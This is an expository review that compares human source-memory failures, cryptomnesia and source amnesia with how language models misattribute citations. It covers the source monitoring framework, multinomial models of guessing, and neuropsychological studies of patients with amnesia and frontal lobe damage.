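# Human source-memory errors and cryptomnesia as a guide to how language models misattribute what they know

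## Knowing a fact and knowing where it came from

Source memory is a person's memory for where, when, how or from whom they learned something. It can fail even when the person still remembers what they learned. Psychologists have described this failure since the early twentieth century, first in patients with memory disorders and later in healthy people. Language models make mistakes that look similar when they answer a question correctly but cite a document that the answer did not come from, or one that does not exist.

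Schacter, Harbluk and McLachlan (1984), in *Retrieval without Recollection*, describe a young man with a badly damaged memory after a head injury. An experimenter asked him obscure questions, such as who holds the world record for shaking hands, and told him the answers (Theodore Roosevelt, in that case). Twenty minutes later he could recall or recognise over half of the answers, but he remembered the source of only about one in nine of those. For the rest, he mostly said that he had guessed or had read the answer in a newspaper or magazine. A matched control subject remembered the source of every answer they got right.

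In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) gave several language models questions along with passages retrieved by a search system, and had them cite those passages in their answers. The researchers then took a value that appeared in both the answer and the passages, such as a date, replaced it throughout the passages with a false one, and asked again. The models usually followed the altered text. But Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from Alibaba, repeated the original value in 35 of the 426 cases with a clear outcome. All 35 answers cited passages, even though the researchers had removed the original value from every passage.

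The patient and the model both gave the right answer but the wrong source, and their errors ran in opposite directions. The patient attributed a fact heard minutes earlier to some older reading, while the model attributed a fact from its training to the page it had just received.

### Item memory, source memory and how they fail

Item memory is memory for the content itself, such as a word, a face or a fact. *Examining the relationship between processing fluency and memory for source information* gives the example of someone who remembers enjoying a dish but not which restaurant served it, and so has the item without the source. The usual laboratory test asks about the item first and then the source. As the HED Task Catalog's *Source Memory Task* describes it, people study items from two or more sources, such as words in a male or a female voice. Later they judge whether each item is old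 or new, and name the source of the ones they recognise. Only recognised items count towards source accuracy, so forgetting a word does not also count as forgetting the voice.

Item and source are less distinct than their names suggest. *Relationship Between Item and Source Memory* reports the view that there is no essential difference between them. On this view, the item is whatever a person attends to, and the source is the surrounding information. If a diner set out to remember the restaurant, the restaurant would be the item and the other details of the meal would be the source.

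Source monitoring is the set of judgements people make about where their memories came from. They need to make these judgements because, as Johnson and Mitchell argue in the encyclopedia article *Source Monitoring*, a memory does not typically come with a label stating its origin. One of their everyday examples of an error is telling a joke to the person who told it to you. Reality monitoring is the special case of deciding whether a memory came from the outside world or from one's own mind, as when someone wonders whether they took their medication or only thought about taking it.

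Schacter and colleagues define source amnesia as retrieving information from an experiment with no recollection of how one acquired it. They reserve the term for a fairly drastic loss. If two experimenters read statements to someone who later recalls a statement but credits the wrong experimenter, Schacter and colleagues call the error source forgetting, because the person still knows that the statement came up in the session. A person with source amnesia attributes the statement to a guess, the radio or a newspaper. Other psychologists use the term more loosely. *Rapid source forgetting across modalities* applies it to ordinary participants who had just seen a colour word and a colour patch and could not reliably say which colour had come in which form. This looser sense, knowing a fact but being unable to say where it came from or getting the source wrong, is easier to apply to language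 models because it requires no claim about a lost experience.

Cryptomnesia, literally "hidden memory", is retrieving something old and taking it for something new. *Contexts of Cryptomnesia* describes people who believe they produced an idea that they unwittingly retrieved from memory. Walsh, in *From Mars to Oprah*, traces the term to Spiritualist mediums, whose reported encounters with the supernatural were reworkings of ordinary experiences they had forgotten; experimental psychologists and literary critics later narrowed its meaning to unconscious plagiarism.

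The definition of cryptomnesia covers two separate mistakes, and *Creativity Predicts Cryptomnesia Memory Errors in a Word Puzzle Paradigm* (Outlaw-Bradley, Keicher and Hall, 2022) counts both. A person can credit themselves with someone else's idea, or believe that an idea they have met before is original. Loterre's thesaurus entry for *cryptomnesia* also includes the person's own earlier work. A songwriter who reuses her own old tune and believes it is new is therefore wrong about whether it is new but right about who wrote it.

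### Three errors, and one that fits badly

A person or a model can fail to name a source, name a real but incorrect one, or mistake borrowed content for their own.

The mildest source-memory failure is being unable to name a source. Someone who says "I know this, but I couldn't tell you where I read it" admits a gap without asserting anything false. A model does the equivalent when it declines a request for a reference. Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked models without web search to fill in references missing from biomedical passages. Their paper, *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, treats declining as the appropriate response when a model cannot ground a citation.

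Naming a real but wrong source is worse for people who rely on it, because they look in the wrong place with some confidence. The person who credits the other experimenter makes this error, and so does a model that cites an existing paper it didn't get the claim from.

When people mistake borrowed content for their own, they leave the outside source out of their account altogether. In 1911 the psychologist Claparède described a patient with amnesia to whom he had read a story. A few minutes later she could recall some of its details, but she denied that anyone had read her a story and said the idea had merely passed through her mind by chance. The young man's "I guessed" is a borderline case of this error, because he named no source but did treat the answer as coming from his own mind.

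"Taking for one's own" describes a belief in people, but for models it is safer to classify the error by what they write. A model asked for something new may return something old without attribution, or it may write that it composed a passage that came from elsewhere. The classification does not depend on whether the model holds anything like a belief about the source.

Invented sources don't fit this scheme well. The young man's "newspaper" was vague, and there was probably no particular article behind it, but a model will supply a title, authors, journal, year and identifier for a paper that nobody wrote. Topaz and colleagues therefore count invented papers separately from refusals and from real papers with faulty details. In one such faulty citation, a model gave the exact title of a published study of cardiovascular fat tissue with the identifier of a paper on orthodontics.

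*Redefining "Hallucination" in LLMs* (Berberette, Hutchins and Sadovnik, 2024) proposes the label "source amnesia" for certain model errors. The label covers both a non-existent article that Llama-2 gave as the source for its description of detritivores (animals that feed on dead matter) and text that closely paraphrases existing material without attribution. The made-up article is a false answer to a question about sources, whereas unattributed paraphrase can happen when nobody has asked about sources, so there is no reason to assume in advance that the two errors have the same cause.

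### What a language model has to go on

A language model is a program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. Its developers train it on a very large collection of documents, such as web pages, books, scientific papers and computer code. During training, the model predicts the next piece of a document, and the training procedure adjusts a large set of numbers, called weights, to make similar predictions slightly better. Qwen2.5-7B has about 7.6 billion weights. Only the weights remain in the model after training. The model cannot look up the documents it was trained on, and ordinary training does not record which document changed which weight.

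The prompt is the text the model receives when someone uses it. It includes the question, the conversation so far, any instructions from the developer, and any documents the user attached or a search system fetched. The prompt does not alter the weights, and the model can draw on all of it while writing its answer.

Parametric knowledge is what a model can answer from its weights (also called parameters), with no document in the prompt. Qwen2.5-7B was using parametric knowledge when it gave a date that no longer appeared in its passages.

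So "where did you get that?" can mean three different things when a user puts it to a model.

- *Which training document did the answer come from?* A document that the model names from its weights, without searching, is an internal citation. It can be a sensible one without involving any memory of learning. Take a student who knows that Watson and Crick described the double helix in 1953, and who got both the finding and the names from a textbook. Naming Watson and Crick shows item memory about the scientific literature, and the student may have no recollection of the textbook. A model can associate claims with famous papers in the same way.
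- *Did the answer come from the prompt or from the model's own knowledge?* Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *Context or Knowledge*, call the model's reply to this question a source report. In their illustration, a model answers "Paris" when asked for the capital of France, whether the document in the prompt is about France or about something irrelevant. It then reports the document as its source in the first case and its own knowledge in the second.
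- *Were these the user's words or the model's?* After a long exchange, a model may have to say who proposed an idea. This is reality monitoring, and *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) tests it under that name in six open models.

A single sentence can combine facts from two sources. *CiteEval* (2025), a method for grading citations, discusses the statement that a network hub repeats everything it receives, whereas a switch can identify and direct traffic. The retrieved source supports the part about hubs. The part about switches came from the model's own knowledge, but one citation at the end appears to cover both. *CiteEval* lets graders use citation number zero to mark parametric facts, which are those that come from the model's own knowledge.

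The model also has very different evidence available for these questions. It can no longer consult a training document when someone asks about it, much as a person trying to remember who said what can't replay the conversation. But the prompt is still available, so the model could in principle check whether a date came from the attached passage, or who proposed an idea in the transcript. People rarely have such a record. Errors about the prompt should therefore be rarer than errors about training documents, though the altered passages show that having the text available does not guarantee a correct citation.

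### The named source, the supporting document and the causal source

Judging any of these answers requires distinguishing the named source, which the model cites, from supporting documents, which state the answer, and the causal source, which led the model to it. In an invented example, all three are different. Someone asks a model which bridge in the town of Harrowmere opened in 1874, and it correctly answers "Kettle Bridge." Asked for its source, the model names a county gazetteer, a real book that mentions the bridge but gives no date. An engineer's report in the town archive records the opening in 1874, so it is a supporting document, but the model cannot have learned from it because nobody has ever scanned it. The causal source is a web page with a pub quiz question about which bridge opened in 1874. The page lists Kettle Bridge first among four options but neither states nor implies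 the answer. Without that page in its training documents, the model would have picked another bridge.

Most real cases are less extreme because the causal source usually states the answer, which makes it a supporting document too. Suppose instead that the model learned the date from a local-history blog but, when asked for its source, named the engineer's report. A reader who checks the report in the archive will find the date confirmed. The citation is therefore good evidence for the date, even though it misstates where the model learned it.

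Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*, define the distinction formally. A corroborative source is one whose content supports the answer, for instance by stating it word for word or by entailing it. The same source would corroborate the same answer from any other model. A contributive source is a training document that affected the output. One of their tests compares a model's answer to a question with the answer it gives when retrained without one document. The document contributed if the new answer no longer supports the original. For example, suppose the model originally gives the moon's diameter as 3,475 kilometres. If removing a document changes the answer to "at least 3,000 kilometres", the document contributed. If the answer becomes 3,475,000 metres, it did not, because the content is the same.

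When a thousand pages state a well-known fact, such as the moon's diameter, deleting any one of them probably changes nothing, so by this test no single page contributed. The causal source is then the whole group, and there is no good answer to which document the model learned the fact from. That question makes most sense for obscure facts, which perhaps only one page states.

A causal source can also be in the prompt, a case that Worledge and colleagues' contributive definition leaves out. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) distinguish a correct citation to such a document, where the document supports the statement, from a faithful one, where the model actually relied on the document. They call it post-rationalisation when a model answers from prior belief and attaches a document that happens to agree. Abbas and colleagues' substitution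 test checks for this by changing the passage and seeing whether the answer changes too. A check for support cannot detect it, because if they had left the passages unchanged, a citation to one containing the date would have passed even if the model had answered from memory. The substitution test is imperfect, since the share of answers it attributes to memory rises as the false date moves further from the true one.

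With people, too, the source they name, a source that would support their answer, and the source that caused it can all differ. The young man named a newspaper, and a book of records would have supported his answer, but he had learned the fact from an experimenter twenty minutes before. The psychologists could be sure of the cause because they had supplied the fact themselves. In their own experiments, Schacter and colleagues made facts up, such as that Bob Hope's father was a fireman, so that a correct answer could have come only from the session. Researchers who study a finished language model seldom have that advantage. They have its answer and the source it names, and they can look for supporting documents, but they usually don't know the causal source.

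People make source errors more often under some conditions than others, and psychologists have identified many of those conditions. If models shared the pattern, we could predict which of their citations to distrust. But a person judges where a memory came from by what comes to mind with it, such as a voice or a room, while a model has its weights and a prompt that is still available to it. Similar mistakes may therefore have quite different causes, and the pattern of human errors may not predict which errors models will make.

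## How people assign a memory to a source: theory and measurement

The source monitoring framework is the best-known account of how people work out where a memory came from. Marcia Johnson, Shahin Hashtroudi and Stephen Lindsay set it out in their 1993 article *Source Monitoring*. They argued that people infer the source from the qualities of the memory, much as someone might use the light and buildings in a photograph to work out where a friend took it. People also use general knowledge, so they can name the right source without remembering it. Psychologists therefore use a small mathematical model to separate memory of the source from guessing.

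### Working out a source from the details

An event has many features, including the place, the people, the emotions and the person's thoughts at the time. The person stores some of these features in memory and later recalls only some of those. According to Johnson and Mitchell, the person then compares what they recall with their beliefs about what different kinds of memory are like.

Suppose Nadia knows that the bakery on her street is closing and wonders how she knows. She recalls a man's voice, a smell of coffee and a flash of annoyance. She would expect those details from a conversation, not a newspaper, so she concludes that somebody told her. If she had instead recalled puzzling over the half-empty shelves, she would have concluded that she worked it out herself. Such traces of mental effort matter most in reality monitoring. Compared with memories of real events, memories of imagined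 events usually contain less about sights, times and places, and more about the thinking that produced them.

Sometimes people recall a fact and hardly anything else. According to Johnson and Mitchell, they may then attribute it to general knowledge, inference or belief, because they expect a memory of an event to include some detail of who, where and when. That would explain why the young man with the head injury said he had guessed answers that an experimenter had just told him. He recalled nothing of the session, so it was reasonable for him to conclude that he had guessed.

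These clues are only a rough guide, since some dreams are more vivid than some waking events. A person can apply a sensible rule, such as "if I can picture it clearly, I saw it", and still be wrong.

People make most source judgements quickly and without noticing. In slower ones, they search for more information and reason about it. In one of Johnson and Mitchell's examples, someone has a vivid memory of Frank talking to Paul at a party, then remembers that Frank was out of town that day. People are more likely to check like this when a mistake would have serious consequences. Slower judgements can also be wrong, because they depend on the person's other memories, biases and goals.

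Johnson and her colleagues treat correct and incorrect attributions as products of the same process, which allowed them to bring together several older findings about false memories. In each case, people supplied something from their own knowledge and later remembered it as something they had seen or heard. People who hear "thread, haystack, sharp" and related words often remember hearing "needle", presumably because they thought of it while listening. People who hear that a man dropped a delicate glass pitcher often remember hearing that he broke it. People who had waited briefly in an office later remembered seeing books there, although there were none.

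### Where an attribution can go wrong

A source can be missing from memory because the person never stored it properly. Details of the source, such as the speaker's voice or the room, have to be bound to the fact to be useful later. Johnson and Mitchell give the hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain, a central role in that binding. Dividing attention during an event weakens the binding, as does concentrating on one's own feelings instead of on what is happening. According to *Examining the relationship between processing fluency and memory for source information*, poor attention can damage source memory more than recognition of the item itself.

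People can also fail to retrieve source details that are still in memory. In the usual test, they see the studied item again without any hint of its source. Symeonidou and Kuhlmann (2021), in *A novel paradigm to assess storage of sources in memory*, added a second test that showed people the original source again. Source memory improved, so some of the sources that people had failed to retrieve must still have been stored. Someone who says "I don't know where I heard that" may therefore still have the source in memory.

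People can misjudge a memory's source even when they recall details about it. Similar sources leave similar details, so remembering a woman's voice is little help if both speakers were women. Errors also increase when people are in a hurry, accept weak evidence, or rely on a detail that doesn't distinguish the sources. Johnson and Mitchell link the evaluation of remembered details to the frontal parts of the brain, where damage can lead people to report events that never happened.

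Researchers can't tell from an incorrect answer alone which of these failures produced it, or from a correct one whether the person remembered the source or guessed it.

### A model that separates memory from guessing

The usual source-memory score counts only recognised items, but it still mixes source memory with source guessing, as *Remedying the Metamemory Expectancy Illusion in Source Monitoring* points out. In 1990, William Batchelder and David Riefer addressed this problem in *Multinomial Processing Models of Source Monitoring* with a family of models that estimate the two separately. In 1996, Ute Bayen, Kevin Murnane and Edgar Erdfelder published the version that many researchers now use, the two-high-threshold multinomial model of source monitoring.

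"Multinomial" means that the model predicts how often people will give each of several possible answers. In the standard test a person sees an item and answers "A", "B" or "new". The thresholds are points at which a person becomes certain. Wulff (2020), in *The Nature of Knowledge Reliance in Source Guessing*, explains that only old items can cross the threshold for recognising something as old, and only new items can cross the one for recognising something as new. Below the threshold the person has to guess. The model has five parameters, all of them probabilities:

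- *D* is the probability of recognising an old item as old. Researchers usually assume that people recognise new items as new with the same probability.
- *d* is the probability of remembering the source of an item, given that the person has recognised it. This is source memory.
- *b* is the probability of guessing "old" when the person can't tell whether an item is old or new.
- *a* is the probability of guessing source A for an item that the person recognises but whose source they don't remember.
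- *g* is the probability of guessing source A for an item that the person has only guessed to be old.

For an item that really came from source A, the probability of the answer "A" is

P("A") = D·d + D(1−d)·a + (1−D)·b·g

Each term is one route to the answer. In the first, the person recognises the item and remembers its source. In the second, they recognise the item, have no memory of the source and guess A. In the third, they don't recognise the item, guess that it is old and guess A. All three routes end in a correct answer, but only the first involves source memory.

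Suppose people hear sentences in two voices, A and B, and all the sentences sound like things A would say. Let D = 0.8, d = 0.25, b = 0.3 and a = g = 0.7. People recognise 80% of the sentences, remember the voice for a quarter of those, and guess A 70% of the time when they don't remember it. For a sentence in voice A, the three routes add up to a 0.20 + 0.42 + 0.042 = 0.662 chance of a correct answer. For a sentence in voice B, the chance is only 0.20 + 0.18 + 0.018 = 0.398, because guesses favour A. The full set of predictions follows.

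| True source | Answer "A" | Answer "B" | Answer "new" | Correct source among items called old |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 66.2% | 19.8% | 14.0% | 77% |
| B | 46.2% | 39.8% | 14.0% | 46% |
| Neither (new item) | 4.2% | 1.8% | 94.0% | – |

Source memory is 25% for both voices, although the last column alone suggests that people remember voice A well and score below 50% on voice B. About 70% of the correct answers for voice A are guesses. If people had no source memory (d = 0), they would still score 70% on A and 30% on B. Their score on A would fall by only seven points, so the loss would barely show in a test that used only sentences from the plausible voice.

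Researchers work in the other direction, from answers to parameters, using the new items. A new item has no source, so any source that people give it is a guess. In the example, people call 6% of new items old and assign them to A and B in a ratio of 70 to 30, so g = 0.7. The 6% is also the probability that people fail to recognise an old item but guess "old", (1−D)·b. People call 86% of old items old, so D = 0.86 − 0.06 = 0.8 and b = 0.3. If people guess the source in the same way for recognised and unrecognised items (a = g), only d remains unknown. By guessing alone, people would assign 60.2% of all A items to A (70% of the 86% they call old). They actually assign 66.2% to A, and a source memory of d = 0.25 accounts for the extra six points.

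*The contribution of semantic control to elaborative episodic encoding* explains why subtracting guesses on new items from the source-memory score doesn't properly correct it. How often people assign a source to a new item depends on how well they detect items as well as on how they guess, so the correction would change with item memory even if source memory stayed the same.

Researchers can add sources to the model. *Source memory for advertisements* includes an answer for when the source was not specified. People can guess this answer too, so giving it doesn't necessarily mean they remember that no source was given.

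### When the raw scores point the wrong way

Schaper and Bayen (2025), in *Manipulating belief partially remedies the metamemory expectancy illusion in schema-based source monitoring*, had students study 64 household objects, each shown with one of two rooms, the bathroom or the kitchen. Half came with the room where people would expect them, such as a toothbrush in the bathroom, and half with the other room, such as shampoo in the kitchen. The students then saw these objects again, mixed with 32 new ones, and said whether each had been in the bathroom, the kitchen or neither.

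In the control group of the first experiment, the students named the correct room for 78% of the expected objects that they called old and 71% of the unexpected ones, so they appeared to remember expected rooms slightly better. The multinomial model gave the opposite result, with source memory at 0.27 for expected rooms and 0.63 for unexpected ones. It estimated the probability of guessing the expected room at 0.65. Guessing alone would therefore be right for 65% of expected objects and 35% of unexpected ones, so the 78% score isn't far above the guessing rate, but the 71% score is far above it.

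The new objects show the guessing directly. Students in this group wrongly called 207 of them old and put 137 of those (66%) in the expected room, although none had appeared in either room. The estimate of memory for expected rooms is imprecise (95% interval 0.05 to 0.51) because memory is hard to detect when guessing gives the same answer. But Schaper and Bayen found a reliable memory advantage for unexpected rooms when they combined their two groups, and they found it again in a second experiment with new students.

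Psychologists call the knowledge behind these guesses a schema, an organised set of expectations, such as what belongs in a kitchen. Stereotypes about people work the same way. Wulff describes an experiment in which a young person and an old person each made equal numbers of statements that participants would expect from the young and from the old. Participants who couldn't remember who had said something still tended to choose the person who fitted the stereotype.

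People can also pick up patterns during the experiment. If three-quarters of one kind of item appear on the left of the screen, people who forget where an item of that kind appeared tend to guess left. According to the probability-matching account, which Wulff reviews, people guess from the frequencies they just observed if they noticed them, and otherwise from their earlier beliefs. Several studies support this account, finding that people rely less on their earlier beliefs when they know during learning which person is young and which is old, and when they know they will have to remember the source.

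Guessing the most plausible source is usually sensible. A person who has forgotten where they saw a toothbrush will be right most of the time if they guess the bathroom. Such guesses stand out in the laboratory because experimenters deliberately put half of the objects in the wrong room. In everyday life the plausible source is often the true one, so a series of correct attributions is weak evidence that a person remembered the sources.

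People aren't good at judging their own source memory either. Schaper and Bayen asked students to predict, after each object, how likely they were to remember its room. In the first control group, 55 of the 60 students gave higher predictions for expected rooms, even though their source memory was worse for those rooms. Another group first listened to an explanation of this illusion for about seven minutes, and 40 of those 60 students still made the same error. Schaper and Bayen think mistaken beliefs explain only part of this. Expected pairs are also easier to take in, and the students seem to have mistaken that ease for a sign that they would remember the room.

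Wulff and a colleague measured hesitation by recording how people moved a mouse cursor towards their answer. People with better source memory moved more directly, with a correlation of −0.36 between source memory and how far the cursor strayed towards the other answer. The cursor's path had no reliable relation to how strongly people relied on stereotypes when guessing.

### Is source memory all or none?

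In the multinomial model, a person either remembers the source of an item or has no evidence about it. In a graded model, which psychologists usually build with signal detection theory, a person has some evidence about the source of every item, and that evidence may be strong, weak or misleading. The person answers "A" if the evidence passes a cut-off, and a person biased towards A sets the cut-off lower. On this view, people in the worked example would have a little evidence about most items, and plausibility would influence their answers when that evidence was weak. The 25% would not be the share of items whose source they remembered.

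The two sides argued for years over whether a plot of source judgements is straight or curved. Researchers ask people how confident they are, then plot correct "A" answers against incorrect ones as the standard for saying "A" becomes more lenient. A simple threshold model predicts a straight line, while a graded model predicts a curve. Early results were close to straight, but a later reanalysis found a curve when it included only items that people had recognised with high confidence. Threshold theorists replied that all-or-none memory can also produce a curve if people don't always give the same confidence rating for the same state of memory.

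Batchelder and his colleagues had already been sceptical of this kind of evidence in *Measuring Memory Factors in Source Monitoring*, their reply to Kinchla's criticism. They pointed out that most of his objections relied on curves from simple recognition tests, where people only say whether an item is old. They doubted that the standard analysis applied to source tests, which are more complicated. They defended their model as a good approximation for measuring differences between sources.

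Harlow and Donaldson (2013), in *Source accuracy data reveal the thresholded nature of human episodic memory*, got clearer evidence from a different kind of test. They paired each word with a point on a circle and later asked people to mark the point. If memory were purely graded, weaker memories would produce less accurate marks, and the errors would spread out gradually around the right point. If memory sometimes failed completely, some marks would cluster near the right point and the rest would be guesses scattered around the whole circle. The results fitted the second pattern better. People also failed more often after a longer delay. They couldn't know during study how long the delay would be, so inattention then could not explain the extra failures.

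Some of the scattered marks might not be guesses, because a person can remember a location accurately but attach it to the wrong word. Later work found that these mix-ups, especially between words that people had studied close together in time or space, account for some of the apparent guesses but not all of them. So there seems to be a threshold, though people fall below it less often than the early estimates implied. Memories above the threshold can still differ in precision.

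People can also remember part of a source. *Emotional valence boosts partial and specific source memory* uses a version of the multinomial model with three negative, three neutral and three positive pictures as sources. Someone may remember that a word came with a positive picture but forget which one. A test that accepts only the exact picture would count that person as having forgotten the source.

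The choice of model may matter less for separating memory from bias than the long dispute suggests. *Signal Detection and Threshold Models of Source Memory* fitted one model of each kind to five experiments that manipulated people's biases. The two models were equally valid as measuring tools, and each captured the biases in the parameters intended for them. However, a simulation in *A Comparison of One-High-Threshold and Two-High-Threshold Multinomial Models of Source Monitoring* (Menon and Woodward, 2007) found that two-high-threshold models were more likely than one-high-threshold models to misestimate the true values, overestimating *d* and *b* and underestimating *D*. Modest differences in source memory between two conditions are therefore less trustworthy than large ones, such as Schaper and Bayen's.

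### Why familiar facts lose their episodes

In all these experiments, each item has one source, and people encounter the item a few minutes or days before the test. Most general knowledge doesn't have a single, recent source. An adult who knows that Paris is the capital of France has encountered the fact hundreds of times and usually can't identify the first encounter, or any other that mattered.

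Complementary learning systems theory, which James McClelland, Bruce McNaughton and Randall O'Reilly proposed in 1995, offers an explanation. According to the theory, the brain learns in two ways. The hippocampus quickly records individual episodes and keeps similar ones apart. The neocortex, the brain's folded outer layer, learns slowly, through small changes in the connections between its cells over many experiences. It has to learn slowly because many pieces of knowledge share the same connections, so a large change to fit one new experience could damage what is already stored. Small changes made across a mix of experiences let the neocortex gradually learn what those experiences have in common.

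A child might learn that Paris is in France from a teacher, an atlas, a quiz show and an aunt. "Paris" and "France" occur together every time, so the small changes in the neocortex that link them add up. The classroom and the aunt's voice each occur with the fact only once or twice, so the changes they cause don't build up in the same way. After enough repetitions, the neocortex stores the fact firmly but almost nothing about the occasions on which the child learned it. The hippocampus may keep a few of those occasions for a while, but the fact no longer depends on them.

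This kind of source loss differs from the failures in the source monitoring framework because it can happen even when the child paid full attention every time and the adult judges the evidence carefully. The slow system never kept the occasions as separate memories, and no single occasion was the source, just as no single web page was the source for the moon's diameter.

Brain imaging supports the theory's account of the hippocampus. *Hippocampal activity predicts contextual misattribution of false memories* reports that hippocampal activity tracked the similarity between a person's current context and the one they were retrieving. The researchers could predict from patterns of brain activity which context the next item recalled had come from.

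The neocortex probably doesn't always learn slowly. In *Dissociable effects of schema congruency on item recognition and source memory*, Yacoby, Greve and colleagues (2026) tested SLIMM, a newer account in which the neocortex can quickly absorb new information that fits an existing schema. In this account, the hippocampus stores surprising events along with their surroundings. If SLIMM is right, people should be most likely to forget the source of the facts they learn most easily. This prediction fits Schaper and Bayen's finding that students remembered the room better when it was the wrong one.

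Yacoby and colleagues' own results fit SLIMM less well. Across four experiments, 138 students looked at scenes containing an expected object, such as a tennis ball on a tennis court, or a surprising one, such as a bear. They rated how surprising each object was, and later tried to remember whether they had called it expected or surprising. SLIMM predicts better source memory only for surprising objects, but the students' source memory was best for very expected and very surprising objects and worst for those in between. They also recognised expected objects mainly by recollecting them, whereas SLIMM predicts a vaguer sense of familiarity.

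Yacoby and colleagues suggest that the students mentally tagged the clearest cases as "expected" or "surprising" during study and later remembered the tag. For the less clear cases, the students relied on what usually belongs in such a scene. This is compatible with Johnson and Mitchell's view that memories don't typically carry a source label, because the tag would be a judgement the students made while looking at the object.

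## Facts kept without their source: patients and experiments

The term "source amnesia" comes from research on hypnosis. Evans and Thorn (1966), in *Two Types of Posthypnotic Amnesia*, taught hypnotised people obscure facts, such as that heat turns an amethyst yellow. Afterwards, some could give the answer but did not remember learning it during the session. In a 1979 follow-up, Evans found this in about a third of deeply hypnotised people and in none of those he had asked to fake hypnosis, so pretending doesn't easily explain it. These studies show that people can remember a fact without its source. But hypnosis is an unusual state, and the hypnotist had suggested that people would forget, so the results can't be used to estimate how often this happens in ordinary life.

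Schacter and colleagues recount that in 1928 MacCurdy told his name and address to several patients with Korsakoff's syndrome, a memory disorder associated with long-term heavy drinking. Minutes later they could pick out the right name and address from a set of options, but they didn't remember that he had told them. Luria described another patient who learned to match words to pictures and still gave the right words a week later, but had no idea how he knew them.

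These cases leave open whether the patients differed in kind from anyone with a faint memory. The doctor was the only source in the session, so a patient who got the source wrong could only name one outside the session. Experiments with healthy people made participants choose between sources within the experiment, so a student who remembered neither room still had to name one. Neither design could show both kinds of error, so nobody could compare how often patients and healthy people made each.

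### Comparing patients with students who remembered as little

Schacter and colleagues fixed this by using two experimenters and made-up facts, and by letting patients name any source. One experimenter asked a question, such as what Alice Reznak (an invented person) was addicted to, and gave the answer, nicotine. After one or four other questions, one of the two experimenters asked it again. Patients who answered correctly then said how they knew. The experimenters also mixed in easy questions, such as what Al Capone did, so that "school" or "television" would sometimes be a sensible source to name.

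The eight patients had severe memory disorders from several causes, including early Alzheimer's disease, head injury and a burst blood vessel. The task was far too easy for healthy people, so 24 students heard a longer list and took the test either 20 minutes or a week later. After a week, the students recalled about as many facts as the patients did after seconds or minutes, which allowed a fair comparison of source memory.

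| | Patients, seconds to minutes | Students, 20 minutes | Students, one week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts recalled | 30% | 55% | 31% |
| *Source given for recalled facts:* | | | |
| Right experimenter | 37% | 85% | 58% |
| Wrong experimenter | 24% | 12% | 36% |
| Neither experimenter | 39% | 3% | 6% |

The last row shows source amnesia in the strict sense, where people forget the whole session as the source. This error hardly rose when the students' memories faded, although they confused the two experimenters three times as often. So weak memory alone doesn't explain the patients' 39%. When patients remembered that one of the experimenters had told them, they chose the right one 61% of the time, close to the students' 64% after a week. Confusing the two experimenters therefore looks like a normal result of faint memory.

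The patients answered all the easy questions correctly and credited the answers to school, newspapers or television, as anyone would. When they made source-amnesia errors about the new facts, they said they had guessed or worked out the answer 70% of the time and named something like a newspaper article the other 30%. The students rarely made this error after a week, and when they did, they always named an outside source, though interviews suggested that some of them used such answers interchangeably with "guessing".

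Schacter and colleagues concede that after months or years, healthy people might lose the source as often as the patients did. But they argue that by then students would also recall far fewer of the facts than the patients. Their argument is plausible for facts heard once, but it doesn't cover facts that people hear repeatedly, such as the capital of France.

### The frontal lobes

One of the eight patients made the error on 6% of recalled facts and another on all of them. Schacter and colleagues ranked the patients on two tests that are sensitive to frontal lobe damage. In one, people sort cards by a rule that changes without warning, and in the other they list as many words as they can that begin with a given letter. Patients who did worse on these tests tended to have more source amnesia (a correlation of 0.74), but they did not reliably recall more or fewer facts. The finding is tentative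 because there were only eight patients and the researchers thought of the analysis afterwards.

*Memory, amnesia, and frontal lobe dysfunction* (Schacter, 1987) describes a similar finding by Squire. He showed people two lists of sentences and later asked which list each sentence came from. He tested healthy people after a longer delay, so that they recognised no more sentences than the patients. Korsakoff patients, who often have frontal damage, were still worse than the healthy people at naming the list. Patients with memory loss from electroconvulsive therapy were not, and neither was a man with damage to the thalamus, deep in the brain. Korsakoff patients who scored worse on tests of frontal function also confused the lists more.

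Schacter and colleagues tried their task on four patients with frontal damage whose memory was otherwise fairly good. After half an hour, none of them credited a recalled fact to an outside source. Together they recalled only about 16 facts, but at the first group's rate about six of these would have been errors, so the absence of any is informative. Schacter and colleagues concluded that a high rate of source amnesia requires a severe memory disorder as well as frontal damage.

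Two later studies by Squire's group complicated that conclusion. Shimamura and Squire (1987), in *A Neuropsychological Study of Fact Memory and Source Amnesia*, taught patients with amnesia little-known facts and later asked for both the fact and its source. Patients who made many source errors recalled about as many facts as those who made few. Janowsky, Shimamura and Squire (1989), in *Source Memory Impairment in Patients with Frontal Lobe Lesions*, studied patients with frontal damage but no amnesia. They taught 20 trivia facts to seven of these patients and to healthy people, then tested them about a week later. The patients recalled about as many facts as healthy people of their age but attributed more of them to the wrong source. So frontal damage without amnesia can impair source memory, at least over a week, even if it doesn't cause the rapid and drastic loss that Schacter's group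 saw.

### What a dissociation can prove

Neuropsychologists call this pattern a dissociation, meaning that damage impairs one ability and leaves another more or less intact. People who recall the same number of facts can remember different numbers of sources. This rules out the simplest view, in which a person has one memory of an event and loses facts and sources together as that memory weakens.

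Source tests may simply be harder than tests of the facts themselves, so these results don't show that the brain stores facts and sources separately. A runner with a sore knee may be able to walk but not sprint, even though both use the same legs. *Control the source* gives two reasons why source tests would depend more on the frontal regions that control retrieval: the item itself is a strong cue in a recognition test, and a source test requires the person to choose between competing sources.

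A double dissociation, in which different kinds of damage cause opposite patterns, would be better evidence, because difficulty alone can't explain both patterns. In 1995 Glisky and her colleagues found something close to it in healthy older adults. Those who did well on tests of temporal-lobe function had better memory for items, and those who did well on frontal tests had better memory for sources. But damage to the hippocampus and the regions around it usually harms both kinds of memory to a similar degree. A double dissociation in patients would require some who lose facts but keep their sources, and they are much harder to find, perhaps because people can seldom report the source of something they have forgotten.

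Glisky's group later reduced the source problem in the older adults with weak frontal scores by giving them a task that made them think about the item and its source together. These people could evidently connect the two when prompted, but did so less on their own. That fits the view that the frontal lobes direct memory but the sources are stored elsewhere.

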